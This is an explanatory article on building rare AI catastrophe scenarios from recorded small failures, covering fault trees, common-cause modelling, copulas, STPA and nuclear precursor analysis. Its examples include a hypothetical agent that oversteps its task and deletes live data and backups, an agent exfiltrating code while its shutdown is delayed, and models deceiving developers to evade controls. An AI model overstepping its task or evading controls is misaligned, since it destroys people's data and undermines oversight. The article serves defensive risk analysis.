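# Composing Rare Catastrophic AI Incident Scenarios from Smaller Recorded Failures

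## What it means to compose a scenario from smaller failures

A composed scenario is a hypothetical severe event that an analyst builds by joining separately recorded failures. Engineers have long reasoned this way about nuclear plants and aircraft, where small faults are common and disasters rare. Artificial intelligence (AI) has the same imbalance. The worst AI events that people worry about, such as a system causing widespread blackouts, have few precedents or none, while records of smaller failures are growing in number. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) draws on 1,901 AI incidents pooled from three databases. Analysts compose scenarios in the hope that these small records contain, in pieces, some warning of the large events.

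The Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, gave two reasons why statistics often fail for rare events: the sample may be too small, and the system may have changed since the data were collected. Both apply to AI, where developers replace their models within months, so counting past disasters is not enough. Her alternative is to break the system into parts and analyze them. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) uses the term "failure scenario" for a conjunction of events that leads to a system failure. These events may be technical faults, human actions or outside shocks such as an earthquake. An analyst can often learn something about each event even when nobody has ever seen the full scenario occur.

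### An invented example

The following case is an invention. A company sets an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out steps on a computer by itself) to clear old files out of a test folder. Three things are wrong:

- The agent exceeds its task. It notices copies of the old files elsewhere and sets about deleting those too.
- The agent's credential, the digital key that lets it into the company's systems, is too broad. It opens the test folder, but also the live customer database and the backups.
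- An alert goes unread. The monitoring software sends its warning about mass deletions to a mailbox whose owner left the company in the spring.

An agent that works outside its assigned folder, an access key with broad permissions and an unread warning are each harmless alone. With a narrow key, the agent gets an error message when it oversteps. A broad key does no damage while the agent stays inside its folder, and an unread warning does no harm if nothing is wrong. If all three occur together on a Friday evening, by Monday the company has lost its customer records and their backups.

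William Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, wrote the logic of such cases as a rough equation. He was writing for engineers about nuclear plants, the space shuttle and Concorde, but it fits here:

accident = precursor + exacerbating factors − mitigating factors

Corcoran defines a precursor as a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of something worse. The overstepping agent is the precursor, the broad key is the exacerbating factor, and the dead mailbox removes the mitigating factor that would have stopped the deletions.

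An equation like this is not yet a usable scenario. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists what a well-formed scenario includes: the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may work or fail, and the final harm. The example has all of these, though in little detail. The overstepping is the initiating hazard, and the broad key and the dead mailbox are conditions that may have held for months. The access check and the alert are the barriers, and the loss of the records is the harm.

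Suppose the overstepping was found in one firm's logs, the key in a second firm's security audit, and the mailbox in a third firm's internal review. No one has seen any two of these three faults together. People composing scenarios are usually in this position, and it causes most of the difficulty.

### Finding, judging possible, and giving a probability

An analyst with these records has to find the combination of failures, judge whether it could happen, and estimate its probability. People tend to treat these three tasks as one, and they easily mistake success at one for success at another.

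Finding useful combinations is hard because there are far too many candidates. The 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* would yield about 1.8 million pairs and over 1.1 billion triples, nearly all of them senseless. Paté-Cornell asks for a set of scenarios as complete as knowledge allows, but grouped into classes, since adding detail to each would make their number uncontrollable. Choosing what to combine is largely a matter of skill. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) acknowledges that scenario analysis, the practice of telling structured stories about possible futures, offers no guidance on choosing and combining the forces that drive those futures. The results therefore depend on the participants. People also miss combinations in their own records. Corcoran notes that Concorde's staff kept records of earlier mishaps, such as burst tyres and debris on the runway, but apparently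 never combined them into a scenario of the accident that eventually destroyed an aircraft.

Researchers can also find scenarios without using incident records. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) extracted 12 concrete scenarios of AI escaping human control from 130 written works. One criterion for inclusion was that a text had to explain how the outcome came about, through a narrative or a detailed logical argument. That is a reasonable filter for a catalogue, but a scenario can meet it and still be impossible.

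Judging possibility therefore needs evidence of its own, and experts can wrongly dismiss a sequence as impossible. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, similar relief valves had already stuck open at reactors. Yet few reactor engineers, if any, would have believed that operators would miss the symptoms of a stuck valve, or that they would reduce the flow of water when the signs pointed to too little coolant. If an analyst had described the correct sequence beforehand, engineers would probably have said it could not happen. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011) discusses a remedy from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who argued for "possibilistic" thinking, which considers the worst case, alongside the usual "probabilistic" kind. The invented company's engineers could test possibility directly by giving the agent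 the broad key inside a sealed replica of the network and seeing whether it reaches the backups. If it does, the sequence is possible, at least in the replica, though the engineers would still know almost nothing about how often it happens.

In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell describes a successful example of the last task, giving a probability. Her students studied maintenance data for a popular airliner in a major airline's fleet and discovered that rare maintenance errors sometimes caused the flaps and slats on the leading edge of the wing to drop on one side in flight. No accident had followed, apparently because the drop had never happened at a critical moment. The team calculated the probability of a drop during takeoff, landing or bad weather, which she calls "the probability of an accident that has not happened yet". The airline changed its maintenance procedure.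 This is a nearly pure example of composition, but the team had a recorded fault, good data on it, and a short list of well-understood conditions that would make it dangerous. AI analysts mostly lack these advantages.

Her study of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles went less smoothly. Using data from the first 33 flights, she and Paul Fischbeck estimated the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with poorly bonded tiles as the warning sign. A NASA contractor later redid the analysis using tiles actually lost in flight. Only one had been lost in 68 flights, and the contractor estimated the risk at 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. Both analyses concerned the same kind of accident, which nobody disputed was possible, but their estimates initially differed threefold because they counted different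 small failures.

Describing scenarios and estimating their probabilities are not entirely separate tasks, since anything that has happened is possible. But records of past failures rarely support more than that inference. A count of overstepping agents does not show that any of them ever held a key with broad access, and a tiny probability for one combination of failures is no evidence that the analyst has found the combinations that matter. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes dividing the work between standing teams that write detailed catastrophic scenarios and insurance and risk-analysis groups that estimate their probabilities and losses. Each side would revise its work in response to the other's.

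### The vocabulary of failures and probabilities

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares definitions and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on submissions, accepts "near harm". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm, and so does the European Union's AI Act in its definition of a "serious incident". California's SB 53 is a partial exception, because developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even when nobody has been harmed, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

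This matters for composition because scenarios are built mostly from faults that did no damage. None of the three faults in the invented example would be an incident under the OECD's definition. The screening rules in *Whose Risks Count?* also keep only reports of harm that occurred, which is sensible for counting harms but excludes much of what would be useful for composing scenarios. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that banking and aviation rules use events that stopped short of harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting such events in AI.

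A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes it as an almost complete progression towards an accident, with one event lacking. Corcoran's example is a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s while the workers happened to be at lunch. A precursor, in the sense most relevant here, is a recorded event that would have led to a severe accident if certain further failures had occurred, and it can be far from causing one. An example is the invented agent overstepping with a narrow key and getting an error message. The event would be a near miss if the agent had the broad key and had begun on the live database when a passing engineer pulled the plug. The Academy's note treats a near miss as a particularly severe precursor.

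Nuclear regulators define a precursor numerically. For an event such as an unplanned reactor shutdown, staff calculate the probability of core damage given that event. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the general threshold for a precursor at one in a million, with a higher threshold for some shutdowns, and defines a "significant" precursor as one with a probability of at least one in a thousand.

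The regulators' figure is a conditional probability: the probability of one failure given that another has occurred. The joint probability is the probability that several failures all occur together. One rule connects the two, and Paté-Cornell calls it essential to every calculation of a scenario's chances:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

For three failures, the rule extends to p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B). Suppose, for illustration, that in a given month the agent oversteps with probability 1/50, its key is too broad with probability 1/10, and nobody reads the alerts with probability 1/5. If the three failures are independent, their joint probability is 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 2,500. But the broad key and the unread alerts may both result from one overstretched team. If alerts go unread four times out of five when the key is too broad, the last factor becomes 4/5 and the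 joint probability rises to 1 in 625. Failures are dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of another. The three separate rates are the same in both calculations, so an analyst who had only those rates could not tell which answer was right.

The tail of a loss distribution holds the rarest and largest losses. In most months the invented company loses nothing, in a few it loses an afternoon's work, and very rarely it loses its customer records. The monthly average may look tolerable. Paté-Cornell considers such averages insufficient for anyone averse to risk and wants the calculation to include the extremes, even when their probabilities look small.

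A composed scenario can also serve as a stress scenario, meaning a severe but possible event described in enough detail to test defences or estimate losses. For the invented company, that would mean specifying how many records disappear, how many hours pass before anyone notices, and what recovery costs. A stress scenario does not need a probability, nor does it have to be built from joined records. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) mentions a climate scenario that the oil company Shell created in 1998 about a huge storm hitting the Atlantic coast of the United States. Such stories can stimulate and discipline the imagination when the future may not resemble the past.

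### Perfect storms and black swans

How much of the danger can be found by composing scenarios depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. Paté-Cornell's 2012 paper discusses two popular images of disaster that, she complained, people in industry and government had used as excuses to wait for an accident before acting. A "perfect storm" is a rare conjunction of known events. The phrase refers to three storms that converged off the coast of Maine and did far more damage together than they would have done one after another. The uncertainty is mainly randomness, as with a fair die, where the odds are known but the next throw can't be predicted. A "black swan" lies outside present knowledge. Its uncertainty comes from the limits of understanding, as with a die that may be loaded, and in the extreme case nobody knows that the phenomenon exists.

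Perfect storms and unprecedented events call for different responses. According to PR Newswire's *Government, Industry Can Better Manage Risks Of Very Rare Catastrophic Events* (2012), the summary that the Society for Risk Analysis released with the paper, convergences of known events "can and should be anticipated", and analysts can assess their probabilities with tools that capture dependence. When something has never been seen before, as with the AIDS epidemic when it began, no one can assess the risk in advance, so people can only watch for signals and respond quickly. Paté-Cornell offers probabilities for perfect storms to help people decide what to guard against, but does not promise to predict them.

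In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because an event can look like a black swan to people who have not read the records. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in 2011 was 14 metres high, but the plant's design allowed for only 5.7 metres, a figure based on waves from a 1960 earthquake in Chile. According to historical records, large tsunamis had hit the same area in 869 and 1611, the later one with waves of perhaps 20 metres, but the designers did not use this information.

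Composition addresses perfect storms directly because it combines known failures. Whether it can also reach black swans is much less clear. Joining known parts cannot produce an unknown part, but known parts can interact in ways nobody had thought of, and writing out the chain step by step may be how someone first notices. *Dark Speculation* takes the hopeful view that repeated scenario-writing moves events out of the "presently unknowable" and into the imagined. This claim is partly empirical and could turn out to be false for AI.

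Several kinds of evidence can help in composing a scenario from smaller failures. Probability theory can show how much a shared cause changes the odds of faults occurring together, but not how often AI faults share a cause. Accident records from other industries can show whether small failures gave warning of large ones. Reworking past incidents can show whether analysts find combinations that nobody had listed, and AI incident databases can show which single faults occur and, within limits, how often. Experiments can show whether particular faults occur together under controlled conditions, while case reports from 2026 can prove that some combinations are possible outside the laboratory. Expert estimates and insurers' loss scenarios supply numbers where there is no record, but the quality of those numbers depends on the reasoning behind them.

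## The theory: how the probability of a combination depends on shared causes

Suppose the invented company, which has already lost its customer records once, puts three safeguards between its next agent and the live database. An access check refuses any command that reaches outside the assigned folder. A monitor, a second language model, reads each planned deletion and can block it. A rate limiter freezes the agent's account when files start disappearing too fast. The company tests each safeguard separately against agents that overstep, and each one lets 1 attempt in 100 through. The company loses its records again only if all three fail on the same attempt, and the test results are consistent with a very wide range of probabilities for that.

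### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree works forward from a starting event, in this case the agent overstepping. The analyst adds a fork for each safeguard, in the order in which the safeguards act, with one branch for "works" and one for "fails". Every route from the start to the end of a branch is a complete scenario. Three forks could give eight routes, but once a safeguard has stopped the agent the later ones no longer matter, so this tree has four:

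- The access check stops the agent: 0.99.
- The access check fails and the monitor stops it: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.
- The access check and the monitor fail and the rate limiter stops it: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099.
- All three fail: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

These figures rest on the assumption that the failures are independent. Strictly, the probability at each fork should be conditional on everything that has already happened along the route. If A, B and C stand for the failures of the access check, the monitor and the rate limiter, the last route has the probability

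P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This rule, usually called the chain rule, holds whether or not the failures are independent, and Paté-Cornell calls it essential. It requires P(B given A) and P(C given A and B), but the company measured only P(A), P(B) and P(C). To get one in a million, the analyst has to assume that the monitor fails no more often on attempts that got past the access check than on other attempts.

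The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) wrote for NASA, describes a fault tree as starting from an undesired "top event." The analyst then works backwards, step by step, to find what would be necessary and sufficient to cause it. Logical gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if any input does. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* uses AND gates to model redundant designs. For the company, the top event is the loss of the records. Below it is an AND gate with four inputs: the overstepping agent and the failure of each safeguard. Each safeguard's failure can have its own OR gate below it. For example, the access check might fail because the agent's key is too broad or because the permissions service is down.

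The main product of the tree is its list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic faults that is sufficient for the accident, but would not be if any one fault were removed. The analyst finds these sets by writing the tree as a logical formula and simplifying it. The overstepping belongs to every cut set here, so the formula below omits it. If the safeguards have separate faults a, b and c, each affecting only one safeguard, the loss requires "a and b and c", which gives one cut set with three members.

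Now suppose that all three safeguards read the same configuration file, which lists the protected folders, and that somebody has left the customer database off the list. Call this fault X. Each safeguard fails if it has its own private fault or if X holds, so

loss = (a or X) and (b or X) and (c or X) = X or (a and b and c)

The loss occurs if X holds, which makes all three brackets true, or if all three private faults occur together. The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, {X} and {a, b, c}. Engineers call a cut set with one member a single point of failure. Here, that single point is a missing line in a file, which defeats all three safeguards on the company's diagram.

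None of this helps with a fault the analyst never included. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only one top event and only the faults the analyst judges realistic. Engineers who would have dismissed the Three Mile Island sequence would have left it out of their tree. The tree also treats every event as a plain success or failure, which suits a valve better than a language model that interprets a command only partly correctly. Still, the handbook's foreword gives nearly the whole argument for composing scenarios when it claims that severe accidents emerging from several frequent and nearly harmless events are often a greater danger than rare individual mishaps, though it provides no figures.

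According to the same foreword, an early calculation gave such a low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry began to use the method after Three Mile Island, and the American nuclear regulator published the original *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

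### How little the separate rates determine

Suppose each of three safeguards lets through 10,000 of a million attempts. If the failures are independent, about one attempt gets past all three. But the three sets of 10,000 might not overlap, and then no attempt succeeds. Or they might be the same 10,000 attempts, perhaps because none of the safeguards can distinguish certain deletions from routine cleaning. Then the probability of getting past all three is 0.01, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

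These two extremes are the Fréchet bounds, which carry the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For three events:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2) ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

If each failure has a probability of 0.01, the company's test results are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to 0.01. The upper end is ten thousand times what the probability would be if the failures were independent. More testing of the same kind would not narrow the range, even if it confirmed each rate to ten decimal places, because it would not measure how often the failures occur together.

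Testing pairs helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose the company tests the three safeguards two at a time and finds that each pair fails together once in 10,000 attempts, as it would if the safeguards failed independently. The probability that all three fail together can still be anything from 0 to 0.0001, because the attempts that defeat one pair may be the same ones that defeat the other two. The top of that range is a hundred times the probability if the failures were independent. An analyst who composes a scenario from three separately recorded faults usually has no data even on the pairs.

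### Common causes and the beta factor

To get a single number from this range, the analyst has to make an assumption about why failures coincide. The simplest method in nuclear engineering is the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failure probability into two parts. A fraction β comes from a common cause that disables every component in the group, and the rest comes from faults that occur independently in each component.

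Let β be one tenth. Each safeguard still fails with probability 0.01, but 0.001 of that is due to the shared configuration file and 0.009 is private. Ignoring a negligible overlap between the two parts,

P(A and B and C) = 0.001 + 0.009³ = 0.001 + 0.000000729 ≈ 0.001

The probability that all three safeguards fail together is about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times what it would be without the shared cause, even though nine tenths of each safeguard's failures are independent of the others. The chain rule shows why. The access check fails with probability 0.01. Given that failure, the probability that the monitor also fails rises from 0.01 to about 0.11. Given both failures, the rate limiter fails with probability 0.93, because two safeguards rarely fail on the same attempt unless the shared cause is present. The product of these three probabilities is about one in a thousand.

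| Assumption about the three failures | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| Independent | 0.000001 |
| β = 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| β = 0.1 | about 0.001 |
| They always coincide | 0.01 |

The model also suggests that the company would reduce risk more by separating its safeguards than by adding another. If the safeguards failed independently, a fourth of the same quality would cut the risk by a factor of 100. With β at 0.1, a fourth safeguard that reads the same configuration file would cut the risk by less than 0.1%. Giving the three existing safeguards separate configuration files, so that β drops to 0.01, would cut the risk about tenfold.

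β is hard to estimate, and the value of one tenth used here is only an illustration. Nuclear analysts begin by asking which components could share a cause. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) group components that are similar in, for example, mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, NRC staff raise its failure probability. They also adjust the probability of a common-cause failure across its group, because a fault in one component is evidence about the others. In their experience, this second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk. The same questions make sense for AI safeguards, which may share a base model, a supplier or a set of credentials. An agent and its monitor that run on the same model are an obvious group, but experiments are needed to measure how often such models err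 on the same inputs.

The beta-factor model is also crude. In its basic form, the common cause disables either the whole group or nothing, so the model cannot represent a shared fault that disables two safeguards but not the third. More elaborate versions assign a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures, but estimating those probabilities requires records of multiple failures.

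### Copulas and the tail

Many losses come in amounts, such as hours of outage or numbers of deleted records, and then the analyst wants to know whether two amounts tend to be extreme together. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Take two losses, X and Y, and replace each value by its rank within its own distribution, so that 0.99 means "worse than 99% of cases". The copula, C, is the joint distribution of those ranks:

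P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where F and G are the separate distributions. Sklar's theorem guarantees that every joint distribution can take this form. This is convenient, because the analyst can fit each loss to whatever data exist for it and choose the dependence afterwards. It is also a little dangerous, because that choice may have no data behind it.

Tail dependence matters most for catastrophes. When loss X is among its worst 1% of cases, loss Y has some probability of being among its own worst 1%. The coefficient of tail dependence is the limit of this probability as the threshold tightens to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the coefficient is zero, the very worst cases of the two losses hardly ever coincide.

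The Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the normal distribution, has a coefficient of zero whenever the correlation ρ is below 1. To see why, write two correlated normal variables as

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

where ε is a normal variable independent of X. Suppose that X has just passed a high threshold u. (When a normal variable passes a high threshold it almost always does so narrowly.) X then lifts Y only to about ρu, and ε has to supply the rest, which means that ε must exceed u × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)). As u grows, so does the amount that ε has to supply by luck, and the probability shrinks towards zero. With ρ at 0.5, the conditional probability is about 13% for the worst 1 in 100, about 5% for the worst 1 in 1,000, and under half a percent for the worst 1 in a million.

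The t copula comes from Student's t distribution. Dividing two correlated normal variables by the same random quantity produces a pair of t variables. When that quantity is close to zero, both variables become large. Extreme values arise mainly in this way, so if one variable is extreme, that is strong evidence that the shared divisor was small. The other variable then has a chance of being extreme too, and this chance does not fall to zero however strict the threshold. With ρ again at 0.5 and four degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how heavy the tails are), the conditional probability is about 29% at a threshold of 1 in 100 and 26% at 1 in 1,000, and it never falls below 25%. Even with ρ at zero, it levels off at about 8% as the threshold becomes stricter.

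The shared divisor acts as a common cause. In the beta-factor model, too, if the safeguards become more reliable while β stays at one tenth, the probability that the monitor fails given that the access check has failed levels off near one tenth. An analyst who picks a Gaussian copula in effect assumes that shared causes account for an ever smaller fraction of failures as failures get rarer.

Ordinary data give little help in choosing between the two copulas, which can have the same correlation and look much alike in everyday cases. For events with a probability of 1 in a million, however, their conditional probabilities differ by a factor of more than fifty. Only data on joint extremes could distinguish them, and there are hardly any for AI. In *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, which applies actuarial methods to AI subscriptions, Gomes (2026) finds no historical record of AI catastrophe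 losses large enough to fit a tail-dependence parameter and suggests borrowing from data on cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases. The paper also wrongly lists the Gaussian copula among the tools that induce tail dependence.

### A simulated warehouse

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) combined several of these tools in a toy model of a logistics business. Each day's shipments go through demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery, and the model adds up the results of the three stages. Perrier compared a business with no AI, one that uses AI-driven robots for picking only, and one that uses AI at every stage.

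For each stage that adopts AI, the model replaces the old distribution with a mixture:

F(t) = (1 − ε) × F_ordinary(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Most of the time the AI performs better than what it replaced. For example, picking takes 8 time units on average instead of 10. But with a small probability ε, which Perrier set at about 2% for picking, the time taken is drawn from a Pareto distribution, whose heavy tail allows very long delays.

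There are few records of AI failures to fit these curves to, so Perrier proposes "lookalike" distributions, borrowed from something similar. The analyst might start from the picking times of older, non-AI robots and add a heavy tail, or assume at first that the AI system behaves just like the process it replaces. As real data arrive, the analyst re-estimates the parameters and tests whether the curve still fits. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a similar practice for systems still in design, where generic data can give a rough range. An appendix to Perrier's paper also sketches a way to ask a language model to invent plausible forecast errors and treat them as observations. A good fit to those would show very little about how a forecasting system fails, because the language model made the errors up.

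Perrier linked the stages in two ways. One used a Gaussian copula, with a moderate correlation between forecasting and picking and a weaker one between picking and delivery. The other used a Markov chain with three states (normal operation, minor failure and major failure), where the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. In this model, introducing AI made minor failures less likely but added a new, unlikely route to major failure. Repeated random simulation then gave a distribution of totals for each case. In the results below, "value at risk" is the total that 95% of runs stay under, and "expected shortfall" is the average of the worst 5%.

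| Version of Perrier's model | Use of AI | Mean | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Gaussian copula | Picking only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Gaussian copula | All stages | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Picking only | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain | All stages | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

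In both versions, the business that uses AI at every stage has the worst expected shortfall. In the copula version it also has a lower value at risk than the business without AI, so a manager who looked only at that measure would think AI had made the business safer. AI lowers the mean in the copula version, and using it for picking alone improves the expected shortfall. Both effects are reversed in the Markov version. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean while making the tail heavier, but only one of the four cases with AI, the copula version with AI at every stage, has both a lower mean and a higher expected shortfall than the business without AI.

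Even the point on which they agree follows from Perrier's inputs and is not a finding about AI. Perrier took the forms of the baseline distributions from the literature as examples and hypothesized the AI distributions, including the 2% chance of extreme failure. Perrier also chose the correlations and transition probabilities, which the paper does not print. The output has a heavy tail because Perrier put extreme failures into the input. Some inputs also look odd. The distribution meant to supply extreme forecast errors has a mean of 3.74, but an ordinary error of the AI forecaster is about 8 in size, so most of the "extreme" errors are smaller than the ordinary ones. The baseline mean of 12.97 is roughly the sum of an average forecast error of zero, a picking time of 10 and a delivery time of 3. Perrier seems to have added a percentage error to two durations, in which case a large negative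 forecast error could cancel out a slow delivery.

The Gaussian copula is the bigger problem for studying combined failures. It has no tail dependence, so the worst totals in that version come mostly from one stage going badly wrong by itself, and rarely from several stages failing badly together. A t copula with the same correlations would be easy to substitute, and comparing the two would show how much of the estimated risk depends on the choice of copula. Such comparisons are probably the best use of such a model while its inputs remain guesses.

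### Accidents in which no component fails

All the methods so far treat an accident as a set of failures. Two critics of safety engineering think this leaves out much of the danger. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that in complex, tightly coupled systems, small events interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow in time. The interaction causes the damage, and each event may be trivial on its own. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further and argues that a system can move into a dangerous state even when every component does exactly what its specification requires.

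The invented company could suffer such an accident. Suppose its agent deletes any live file that has a copy in the backups, and its backup software deletes any backup whose original is in the live database. Each rule is sensible on its own. But if both programs check on a Friday evening, before either has deleted anything, each finds the other's copy and deletes its own, so the file is lost. The agent has stayed within its task and the backup software has worked as designed. No log contains a fault, and an analyst who combined every failure the company had ever recorded would not have arrived at this scenario.

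A fault tree can include the clash between the two rules once somebody has noticed it. The basic events in a tree need not be broken parts, so "both programs check at the same time" can be added as an event with its own probability. That leaves open how anyone would notice the clash. The problem is worse for composed scenarios, because they are built from recorded failures, and rules that work well separately leave no such records.

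Leveson and John Thomas's handbook sets out Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding these cases. STPA treats safety as a control problem and looks at who or what gives instructions, to which process, and with what feedback. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the danger is that it will send confidential code outside the company.

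The analysis has four stages. The analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, such as the theft of intellectual property, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system and not a broken part. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint: the agent must not transmit sensitive data to outsiders. Next comes a diagram of the control structure, with the people, teams and programs that give instructions, the instructions themselves, and the feedback that returns. In the third stage the analyst takes each instruction and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

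- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
- Someone gives it when it causes harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last stage looks for reasons why each of these might happen. One instruction in Mylius's analysis is the order to shut down the agent, which can be unsafe if it comes late. In Mylius's scenario, the responsible team detects an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown because the company is under competitive pressure to finish an important project. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The detector and the shutdown mechanism both work, so a tree built from component failures could easily omit this route.

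It is hard to say how much better STPA is than other ways of searching. Mylius found causes the safety case sketch had not covered, but the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same ones. Mylius also analysed a design on paper, not a system in use. The best practical evidence that Mylius cites comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis at the start. That is encouraging, but they made the judgement in hindsight, and it concerns service reliability rather than the behaviour of an AI agent.

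STPA produces no probabilities. Mylius calls it a qualitative technique and defends this by arguing that data on frontier AI are sparse and that quantitative methods can fail for events without precedent. The analysis therefore doesn't estimate how often a team would delay a shutdown, or whether this route to a loss is more likely than the others. An analyst could turn the delay into a fork in an event tree, but someone would have to supply the probability, most likely an expert working without a record. Dependence between safeguards would be even harder to estimate. Pressure to finish a project could also lead reviewers to approve the agent's work too quickly, making the deadline a common cause of failure in two safeguards that appear separate. The control diagram can help an analyst notice that connection, but it doesn't provide a value for β.

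## Other industries' records: nuclear precursors and minor injuries

American nuclear engineers had event trees before they had a systematic way to fill them with evidence from working plants. The Reactor Safety Study, the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors, appeared in 1975. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the Lewis committee reviewed the study and in 1978 urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to apply the same kind of analysis to precursors as they occurred. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer. The programme still runs and is probably the fullest attempt to estimate the chance of a rare accident from smaller recorded failures.

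Sattison considers the timing unfortunate. After Three Mile Island, people urgently wanted to know whether the records held signs of other such accidents. The programme's analysts therefore concentrated more on how close each event had come to damaging a reactor core than on how often each kind of precursor occurred.

### From an event report to a probability

The law requires commercial plants to report to the NRC whenever a safety function fails or degrades, or the plant departs from the conditions of its licence. The programme's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), screened summaries of about 19,400 such reports from 1969 to 1979. Reviewers kept an event if, for example, a system had failed when needed, two or more things had failed together, or the plant had lost all outside electricity. They also kept any event that a reviewer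 thought, from experience, could have led towards core damage. This left 529 events, and a closer reading reduced them to 169 precursors.

Minarick and Kukielka then placed each precursor on an event tree. Most fitted one of four standard starting events: loss of the main feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor, loss of outside power, a small leak of coolant, or a broken steam line. The analysts treated whatever had failed in the real event as failed, but allowed for the chance that the crew could have repaired it in time. They assumed a 90% chance of repair if operators could easily fix the fault from the control room, and 50% if someone had to go to the equipment. They gave each further failure on the way to core damage an ordinary probability, estimated from the same reports where possible. Adding up the probabilities of all the routes that ended in core damage gave the event's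 conditional core damage probability.

Plants often discovered a broken safeguard during a test, when nothing else was wrong. The analysts then estimated how many starting events to expect while it was broken. Suppose a pump is broken for a month at a plant that loses its feedwater once a year, and the remaining backup fails once in 1,000 demands. The broken pump then adds about 1/12 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 12,000, to the probability of core damage.

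### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire among electrical cables while using a candle to check a wall seal for air leaks. The operators shut down the Unit 1 reactor but lost its emergency cooling systems. The main steam valves closed, cutting off both the normal route for removing heat and the steam that drove the feedwater pumps. The crew opened relief valves by remote control to lower the pressure until ordinary low-pressure pumps could push water in. They lost control of those valves for several hours that evening and did not restore normal shutdown cooling until the next morning. The fuel stayed covered with water throughout.

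A review by Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, reproduces the event tree from the original study. The loss of feedwater had happened, and so had the loss of high-pressure water injection, to which the study gave a probability of 1. It put the probability that the crew would fail to lower the pressure at 0.25. If they succeeded, the low-pressure pumps might still fail, with a probability of 0.1. The first two routes to core damage are therefore:

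- The crew cannot lower the pressure: 1 × 0.25 = 0.25.
- The crew lowers the pressure and the low-pressure pumps fail: 1 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.

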